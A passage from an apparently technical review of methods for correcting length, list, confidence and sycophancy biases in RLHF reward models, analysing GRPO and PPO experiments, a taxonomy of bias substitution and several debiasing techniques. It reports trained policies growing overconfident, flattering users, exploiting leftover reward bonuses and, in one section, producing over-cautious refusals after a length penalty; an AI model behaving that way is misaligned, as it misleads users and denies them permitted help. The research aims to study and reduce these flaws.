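Lamparth and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with a length penalty instead of balanced data. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, four in this case. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the second network that PPO trains to estimate expected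 reward.

The reward for a response y to a prompt x was

r(x, y) − λ · tokens(y) / 100,

where r is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, which stayed fixed throughout, and λ is 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a response that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score 4 points higher to earn the same reward. The researchers trained four policies with different seeds at each value of λ. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses of at most 256 tokens.

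The evaluation measured length on 50 new prompts and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which ask for short factual answers without giving options, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right, and a language model checked the answer against the reference. The sycophancy test used 500 questions and measured how often the policy changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user challenged it.

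The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
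| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
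| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers abandoned under challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the answers became 34 tokens shorter, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4 points. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. The policies trained without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the starting policy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, lowered accuracy and raised confidence.

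The accuracy result is less precise than would be expected from 1,000 questions. Sampling error alone would give an interval of about 3 points either side, but the interval at λ = 8 extends about 12 points. Most of that width must come from differences between the four runs, so one or two bad runs may account for much of the average fall.

The sycophancy result is also weak evidence that nothing changed. The published intervals allow for anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10 between λ = 0 and λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that there was little room for an increase because the starting policy already abandoned right answers so often. But it still kept 35% of them, so a noticeable increase was possible.

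### Whether the policy shifted to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty redirected the policy towards confidence. The policy did become more overconfident on TriviaQA, where the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. However, 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

The researchers didn't measure whether the policy was rewarded for sounding confident. The training prompts were general requests, whose answers rarely include a probability, so the rise in stated confidence on trivia questions is probably a side effect of some other change. They argue that Skywork-Llama-8B prefers unhedged answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. Counting hedges in the policies' answers to UltraFeedback prompts would have tested part of this argument directly.

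Even if hedges became rarer, the reward model's preference might not be the cause. Hedges use tokens, so a length penalty discourages them whatever the reward model prefers. Repeating the training with a reward model that is neutral about hedging could separate the two explanations. If confidence rises just as much when the answers reach the same length, the preference for unhedged answers isn't needed to explain the result.

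The loss of accuracy also needs explaining. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policy still had the knowledge but failed to produce it in free-form answers. It might have refused more often or left answers incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure refusals, but consider this explanation unlikely because the grader compared answers with known correct ones and no rescaling of the stated confidence could undo the loss of accuracy. This rules out a problem confined to the confidence scale, but not refusals, which would also fail to match the correct answers. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would help to show whether they were refusals or incomplete.

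At λ = 4, accuracy fell by 4 points and confidence rose by 2, but neither change was clearly significant. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of clear significance to having only four seeds. The published intervals give this explanation some support, since an experiment of this size would usually miss a fall in accuracy of less than about 8 points. The data are therefore consistent with either a small harmful effect or no effect.

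This matters for length balancing because the penalty at λ = 4 brought answers back to roughly the starting policy's length, which is close to what a well-judged correction would do, while the penalty at λ = 8 made them 11% shorter than the starting policy's. The clear harm appeared only at λ = 8.

Balancing has shortened answers by more than that, by 27% in Singhal and colleagues' Stack run and 37% in Bu and colleagues' WebGPT run. The percentages come from different models and tasks, so they don't imply a proportionally larger loss of accuracy. But neither study tested factual accuracy or stated confidence, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed.

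The penalty also left the reward model unchanged, whereas balancing produces a new one, which might reward confident wording more or less than the old one did. The GRPO experiment shows that harm can occur even when the reward model stays the same, but it can't show how often balancing causes harm. It also used only one reward model, one starting policy and one set of training prompts.

### Over-cautious refusals after a length penalty

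Lamparth and colleagues respond to the concern that they tested only one setup by pointing to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a length penalty of the same form. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao's team used PPO to train policies based on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, with a different reward model. Late in training, the penalised policies began to win fewer comparisons judged by GPT-4. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which the length penalty didn't address.

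This supports the general claim that a policy can exploit something else once length is penalised. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the refusals, because they are reported only as examples, with no comparison to an unpenalised policy's refusal rate. The refusals might have appeared without the penalty, which would make them a residual bias.

Wang and colleagues' reweighting experiment showed that refusals are a plausible result of correcting for length. A developer who tracked only confidence could miss them, because a refusal is almost the opposite of an overconfident answer. Harmless requests that sound harmful are the most useful prompts for measuring these refusals.

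### Classifying the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the corrected one changed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
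| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In this table, bias substitution means that the policy's behaviour shifts, whether or not the reward model's weights do. A contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a full success. For example, shorter answers might be better overall but also flatter the user more, and a developer who measured only quality would miss the flattery.

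Lamparth and colleagues classify the run at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the other unwanted feature. Without the 4-point rise in confidence, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection. The classification also depends on using trivia to measure quality. The policies were trained on general requests, and the researchers did not report whether people would prefer the shorter answers to those requests.

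Under the formal definition, a change in either direction counts, so a correction that made the policy less flattering would also be a contaminated success. Because few developers would object to that side effect, the size and direction of each change are worth reporting along with the label.

Noise can also change the label. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes smaller than about two standard errors. A study with few runs has large standard errors, so this rule will more often miss changes in other features and can make a contaminated success look like a full one. They also allow thresholds based on effect size. Setting these in advance, for example at a 5-point change in flattery, prevents a small study from getting a better label because its estimates are imprecise.

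If quality falls, the developer can try weaker corrections. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction c of the estimated length effect and testing several values of c between 0 and 1. If one of these gives a better policy than the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed some of the reward for useful detail, and weakening it won't help.

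With balanced data, the equivalent is to balance partway. If full balance requires a weight of 2/3 on pairs in which the longer response wins, a weight of (2/3)^c subtracts a fraction c of the full amount from the log-odds. At half strength (c = 0.5), the weight is about 0.82. In the first worked example with lists, the pair weight of 0.75 that brought the length weight to zero corresponds to c = 0.71. Each strength needs its own reward model and policy runs, so testing even three or four values takes a lot of compute.

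### Why a fixed test cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that fixed tests can't always distinguish these outcomes. In their proof, every response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated.

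The researchers then consider four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. Under the earlier formula, removing a weight g on length, with g = β = 1, changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
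|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and the second unwanted feature, which makes that feature fall for policies B and C. The table uses −0.5 so that the feature rises instead, and the argument is otherwise the same.

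Removing the reward for length improves quality for policy A, whose long answers tend to be worse, but lowers it for policy D, whose long answers tend to be better. The reward models and test responses are identical in all four cases, so the scores on the fixed test are the same. Adding more features to the test doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every test response, because the outcome depends on what the starting policy tends to write.

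This result shows that four such policies can exist, so no score on a fixed test can guarantee success for every starting policy. It doesn't show that fixed tests are uninformative in practice, or that starting policies usually differ as much as these four.

The proof also relies on a test set that doesn't come from the starting policy. If the developer samples the test responses from that policy and knows β, weighting them by exp(r/β) can distinguish the four cases. This is the same estimate as in the best-of-N test, and it has the same weakness when a few responses get most of the weight. Lamparth and colleagues count the estimate as a measurement of the policy, although it uses no new training.

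A second theorem shows that the policies' outputs are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The developer has to know the average true quality and the average of each unwanted feature under both the original and the corrected reward. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in these averages. The theorem is useful in practice because it doesn't depend on how the second policy was produced, so the same measurements work for penalties, edited reward models and balanced data.

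The guarantee covers only the features the developer measures. A policy could pass tests for length, confidence and flattery and still have started to invent citations. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. Averages can also hide changes. If flattery rises on medical questions and falls equally on questions about films, its overall average stays the same.

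### How well benchmarks predict policy outcomes

Fixed benchmarks predict some of what happens to a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares accuracy on RewardBench with regret, which is how far a policy falls short of what it could have achieved with the correct reward. True quality is unknown, so Wen and colleagues used other reward models as the standard. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and optimised it with both best-of-N selection and PPO.

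Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of added noise. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy outcomes was 0.75 with best-of-N selection and 0.61 with PPO. A moderate penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the PPO correlation to 0.67. Using more responses per prompt in the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

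A correlation of 0.61 helps rule out poor reward models, but it accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the ranking of policies. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. They expected best-of-N outcomes to be more predictable because this method stays closer to the starting policy's outputs. A good best-of-N result is therefore less reassuring for a developer who intends to use PPO or GRPO.

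Benchmarks probably predict less well when a developer compares an original reward model with a balanced one. Noisy labels make a reward model worse overall, and accuracy detects this well, but balancing may change which features the model rewards while barely changing its accuracy. In the re-test of two length corrections, for example, calibration removed the pooled correlation but left some policies selecting worse answers.

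Lamparth and colleagues describe a smaller case from 2024, in which Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train policies on four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average performance, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. But the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run, so the ranking could be due to chance.

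### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues applied their classification to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test of length corrections.

Twelve of the other 25 works tested a policy and reported better quality, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a contaminated success. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in a policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's answers were, although confidence is one of the features a length correction seems most likely to affect.

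These counts describe gaps in the evidence and don't imply that most corrections fail. Some of the twelve methods may have improved quality without side effects. The researchers also set the standard themselves, and most of the works appeared before anyone had proposed it.

Lamparth and colleagues say overcorrection could explain the results of the two studies that balanced data by dropping pairs, but they can't rule out harmful bias substitution. Neither study tried partly balancing the data, which could have shown whether the correction was too strong.

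## Correcting several features at once

Matched pairs, regressions and policy tests can reveal many sensitivities in a reward model, some of which may be worth keeping. A preference for triple spaces or invented quotations can't be justified, but a preference for lists may be, because the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did. The developer therefore needs to decide how much of each sensitivity to keep before choosing a correction method.

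The right length and use of lists depend on the prompt, while the right amount of hedging and agreement depends on whether the answer is right. A fixed bonus or penalty for hedging or agreement would apply equally to right and wrong answers, so correcting these two features requires training examples for which the developer knows the correct answer.

### A length preference that depends on the prompt

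Bu and colleagues keep length in the score and let the prompt determine how much it counts. Their reward model has three output layers on one shared network. They produce a quality score q, a length score ℓ, and a weight p that depends only on the prompt. The total score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · ℓ(x, y).

A longer answer that leads by 0.5 on ℓ gains 0.4 points on a prompt with p = 0.8 but only 0.05 on a prompt with p = 0.1. Training fits q, ℓ and the total each to the preference labels. Extra loss terms raise the correlation between ℓ and token count, push the correlation between q and token count towards zero, and keep the two layers' weights orthogonal.

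The table compares this method with length balancing and with ODIN, an earlier method that also separates quality from length but discards the length score before training the policy. All results are for WebGPT and Vicuna 7B.

| | Original | Length-balanced | ODIN | Prompt-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Failure rate, longer response chosen | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
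| Failure rate, shorter response chosen | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Policy's average length in tokens | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Policy's wins and losses against the original's policy | – | 25% and 45% | 28% and 31% | 37% and 28% |

If the longer and shorter responses won equally often in the test set, the prompt-weighted model would be 61.5% accurate, the balanced model 59.2% and the original 58.2%. The prompt-weighted model's advantage therefore doesn't come only from favouring longer answers, which usually win in the actual test set. Among the corrected models, only its policy won more comparisons with the original's policy than it lost.

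The accuracy gain did not extend to the other base models. The prompt-weighted model was less accurate than the original by 1.2 points with Llama 3 8B and 0.3 points with Vicuna 13B, though still more accurate than the length-balanced model. To check whether p follows real differences between prompts, Bu and colleagues compared the model's reliance on length with human preferences in four forum categories, including legal advice and baking. The two followed similar trends, but four categories are too few to establish that they are related.

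Bu and colleagues measured only one surface feature, length. Their length score is trained on preference labels as well as token counts, so it could also pick up a preference for lists. The prompt weight would then raise or lower both preferences together. Testing the score on pairs of responses of equal length, where only one uses a list, would show whether this happens.

### Balancing length and lists together

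A developer who wants to remove two sensitivities can balance the data on both. In the first example with 1,000 invented pairs, balancing on length alone left the list weight at 0.29 and pushed the length weight to −0.11. Joint balancing instead separates the pairs in which the longer response has the list from those in which the shorter one does.

| Response with the list | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins | Kept in each direction |
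|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| Shorter | 150 | 150 | 150 |

This keeps 800 pairs and brings both log-odds, and therefore both weights, to zero. Balancing on length alone by dropping pairs would also have kept 800, so also correcting for lists removes no additional pairs here.

Joint balancing drops more pairs when the longer response wins in one row and loses in the other. Suppose the longer response wins 450 to 250 when it has the list and loses 50 to 250 when it doesn't. It then wins half of the 1,000 pairs, so length balancing drops nothing. Joint balancing keeps only 600 pairs, but it removes a strong preference for lists that the even split had hidden.

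Joint balancing can also overcorrect. The weights in the first example reach exactly zero only because nothing else affects the labels. If about 0.2 of the 0.59 log-odds in the first row arose because longer answers with lists were correct more often, balancing would subtract that part too. The length and list weights would then be about −0.1 each, so the model would penalise both features. If the developer knows which answers are correct, it makes sense to balance separately among pairs where both are right or both are wrong.

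### Why joint balancing runs out of data

Each feature can favour response A, favour response B or be equal in both, so K features give 3^K patterns. Swapping the two responses reverses every pattern except the one in which all features are equal, which leaves (3^K − 1)/2 types of pair to balance. Two features give 4 types, five give 121 and ten give 29,524.

The 74,508 Skywork pairs that Wang and colleagues used would give about 2.5 pairs per type if they were spread evenly over 29,524 types. With two or three pairs in a type, dropping pairs until both directions have the same number discards half of them on average, even if no surface feature influenced the labels. Real pairs cluster in a few common types, which helps those types but leaves many others empty or with pairs in only one direction.

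Even 29,524 types show which response is longer but not by how much, and they don't distinguish pairs in which both responses have lists from pairs in which neither does. A reward model could still learn to favour length when both responses have lists and penalise it when neither does, as in the earlier example of 800 pairs.

A regression needs far fewer numbers. The developer fits one weight wₖ per feature and gives each pair a training weight of

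ρ = exp(−½ Σ wₖΔφₖ),

where Δφₖ is the chosen response's value on feature k minus the rejected one's, and the sum covers only the features to be corrected. In the first example, this gives the 450 pairs a weight of 0.75 and the 250 pairs a weight of 1.34, so each group counts as about 335 pairs. The other 300 pairs keep a weight of 1.

This version also lets the developer estimate all the sensitivities together but remove only the unwanted ones. Leaving lists out of the sum would bring the length weight to zero and keep the list weight at 0.29. The regression misses interactions unless the developer adds terms for them. Extreme pairs can also dominate training. If five features with weights of 0.5 each all favour the same response, a pair in which that response loses counts twelve times as much as one in which it wins.

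### Counterfactual pairs

New pairs can supply combinations that the original data lack. Kim and colleagues build them in three stages:

1. They rewrite each response in two ways. One rewrite changes its length but not its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other changes its content but not its length, for example by replacing a detail. Length counts as unchanged if the response stays in the same one of five length ranges, and a classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.
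2. They look for pairs whose ranking depends on length. If each response has three versions with altered length, a pair gives six new comparisons. The researchers flag it as length-biased when the reward model's preference reverses in more than half of them.
3. They retrain on corrected pairs. If the model preferred A over B because A was longer, they shorten A to B's length and label B as chosen. They also add pairs in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content.

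The method targets length, and Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the rewards and more concise, content-focused policy outputs. Those results don't show whether rewards for confident wording or agreement changed. The reward for lists may have changed too, because the edits meant to alter only length include format changes. If shortening an answer often removes its list, the new pairs train the reward model on both features at once.

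The relabelling step depends heavily on the reward model's judgment. A reversal shows that length was enough to change the ranking, but not that B is better. If A and B were nearly tied, almost any edit could reverse the order. Asking people to judge a sample of the relabelled pairs would show how often B is better.

As with Bharadwaj and colleagues' added pairs, the rewriter's style could become a cue, because the rewritten response loses both when the researchers shorten A and when they degrade its content. When lengthening B reverses the preference, it adds pairs in which the rewritten response wins, but nothing ensures that there are as many of these as pairs in which it loses.

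To extend the method to other features, the developer needs one kind of edit per feature, so the work grows with the number of features, K, rather than with 3^K. Each edit must still leave every other feature unchanged, which is the hardest part of building matched pairs.

### Penalties on several features during training

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the pairs alone and change the loss. Their method, PRISM, minimises

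−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

averaged over the pairs. K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar surface features and close to 0 when they differ, so the chosen response has to win by a larger margin when surface features can't explain its lead. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature within a training batch.

The settings suggest that R accounts for most of the effect. Both λ₁ and λ₂ rise to 0.1 during training and then fall to 0.06, so K never requires more than 0.1 extra points. But a correlation of 0.7 between score and length would add as much as 0.049 to the loss through R. In the Anthropic data, a rule based only on length lowered the loss by 0.013, much less than this penalty.

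The features include length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's rating of how much the response agrees with or flatters the user. Ye and colleagues also extract features for creativity and helpfulness. Penalising a correlation with helpfulness would work against the purpose of a reward model, so the developer has to set the targets first.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while those of an ordinary reward model built from the same base model correlated strongly with length and noticeably with the other two. Yet PRISM was 90.6% accurate when style favoured the right answer and 46.9% when style favoured the wrong one. This 43.7-point gap is slightly larger than the 42.4-point gap for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks PRISM's penalty.

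One possible reason is Markdown, which RM-Bench varies and the PRISM paper doesn't name among its features. Another is that R, like Bu and colleagues' correlation terms, pools responses to different prompts and can miss a preference within each prompt. The gap for the ordinary reward model trained on the same data would show how much PRISM helped, but Ye and colleagues compare PRISM's RM-Bench accuracy only with that of other published models.

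PRISM's reported average on RM-Bench is 71.0%, 0.9 points above the best of those models, with no error bars. The figures are also inconsistent. PRISM's scores average 71.3% across the three difficulty levels and 73.1% across the four subject areas, although both averages should equal the overall score.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that correlation measures only linear relationships, so it can miss curved ones like those Zhao and colleagues found between length and score. They propose DIR, a method designed to reduce mutual information instead, which is zero only when two quantities are independent.

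DIR trains a second, smaller network alongside the reward model. For each batch, this network learns to predict a surface feature of the pair, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model then learns to predict the preference labels while making the surface feature harder to predict. If the representations contain no information about which response is longer, the final preference can't depend on it. The penalty in the printed loss seems to have the wrong sign, which would make the feature easier to predict, so the sign is worth checking before implementing DIR.

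DIR avoids pooling across prompts because it compares the two responses in a pair. But it may remove too much information. For example, a reward model with no information about which answer is longer can't reliably favour the one that meets a request for a 50-word summary. Making rewards completely independent of length can also penalise thorough answers, as joint balancing can.

The paper applies DIR to length, sycophancy and format. It reports that DIR reduced these biases and improved policies on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks, which include GSM8K and MMLU, would not reveal a growing preference for confident wording or invented citations.

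### Editing the reward model when it scores

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, a method that needs no retraining. It targets length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The researchers use 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace each of those neurons' activity with its median over the 500 examples. This affects 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

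The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the calibration is the one Lamparth and colleagues re-tested.

| Reward model | Correction | Style favours the right answer | Styles match | Style favours the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 32.8 |
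| GRM | Length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 2.6 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 22.8 |
| FsfairX | Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 39.9 |

The paper stresses that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy rises when style is misleading and falls when style is helpful. But the results in its table suggest that this is because CIRM has little effect. It narrowed GRM's gap by 2.4 points and widened FsfairX's by 1.3.

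The changes in accuracy for single features on RewardBench are also small. On pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%, which seems to be a difference of one pair out of 97. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX, even though CIRM targets paragraph breaks. The researchers suggest that corrections for different features may interfere with each other.

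They also used the reward models to label new preference data and trained policies on the labels, which gave a rare measurement of how correcting for length affects another feature. After training on GRM's uncorrected labels, Gemma 2 averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The average rose to 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with the calibration, but was 0.49 with CIRM. With FsfairX, neither length correction raised the average. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a few answers with many exclamation marks could account for the rise with GRM.

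This was not visible in the labels. With GRM, among pairs that differed in their number of exclamation marks, the length penalty lowered the share where the chosen response had more of them from 67.6% to 59.0%. A developer who checked only the labels would have expected the policy to use fewer exclamation marks.

### When correcting only some features makes results worse

Alavi's additive model, which partly explained the UrbanCars results, also applies when several shortcuts remain. It gives each test case a margin equal to the weight on real content, plus the weights of the shortcuts that point to the right answer, minus the weights of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the margin is above zero, and correcting a shortcut removes its weight.

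Suppose real content has a weight of 0.6, length 0.5, lists 0.4 and flattery 0.3.

| Features corrected | Margin when lists and flattery mislead but length helps | Margin when all three mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Length | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Length and lists | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Correcting length improves the worst case but makes a right answer wrong when length had been helping. Correcting lists as well makes both answers right, even though flattery still has a weight of 0.3. In this model, further corrections never lower accuracy in the worst group, and correcting the features with the largest weights first requires the fewest corrections.

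These results assume that every training example was edited. In Alavi's simulations, when only half the examples were edited, the corrected shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Mixing counterfactual pairs into the original data is closer to this partial editing, so it should weaken a bias rather than remove it.

The theory also covers edits that accidentally change the content but keep the old label. Let p be the share of training examples in which the real content matches the label, and let s be the probability that the uncorrected shortcuts give to a label when they all point to it. Every group stays correct as long as the share of faulty edits is below

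(p − s) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.95 and s is 0.9, the limit is 5.6%. It rises to 16.7% if further corrections lower s to 0.8, and to 50% if no shortcuts are left and s is 0.5. Faulty edits are therefore most dangerous when many shortcuts remain. If a check of 100 randomly chosen edits finds no faults, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

Alavi also describes an extreme case, a simulation with 1,000 noiseless examples in which a single faulty edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This can happen only if the uncorrected shortcuts match the label every time. In preference data the longer response typically wins 55% to 65% of the time, so such a collapse is unlikely.

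### How far the theory applies to reward models

The same arithmetic applies when a reward model with additive features ranks two responses. The margin is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and the groups are the combinations of surface features that favour the rejected response. The formula for faulty edits is less reliable here because it assumes that the shortcuts are independent given the label, and length and the use of lists usually aren't.

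In Alavi's model, the label causes the shortcuts, so editing a shortcut leaves the label valid. But in preference data, length can influence the label, because annotators read the responses before choosing one. If an annotator chose an answer for its length, shortening it and keeping the label creates a misleading example.

Suppose that, in the first example with 1,000 pairs, the developer edits the responses so that length is random but keeps the lists and every label. The responses with lists still win 600 to 400, but length no longer explains any of their wins, so the fitted list weight rises from 0.29 to 0.41. Reweighting the same data on length left it at 0.29. Randomising length can therefore create shifted bias even in an additive model, unless people judge the edited pairs again.

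A policy can also exploit a small remaining bonus even when the reward model ranks responses correctly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting several features together doesn't solve this problem if the developer still tests only on fixed responses.

### What to report

The gaps that Lamparth and colleagues found in published reports of corrections would take little space to fill, as these invented entries show.

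| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Features balanced | Length, in bins of 10 words; lists, present or absent; separately for each type of prompt |
| Target for each feature | No reward for padding; human preference rate for lists |
| Features probed | Length, lists, bold text, hedging and agreement, with 800 matched pairs each and placebo paraphrases |
| Controls | Random subset of the same size with the same mix of prompts |
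| Seeds | Five reward models per dataset and three policies per reward model |
| Policy check | Two starting policies; accuracy, length, stated confidence, refusals and flattery after training |
| Features left untested | Citations, jargon, humour and all languages except English |
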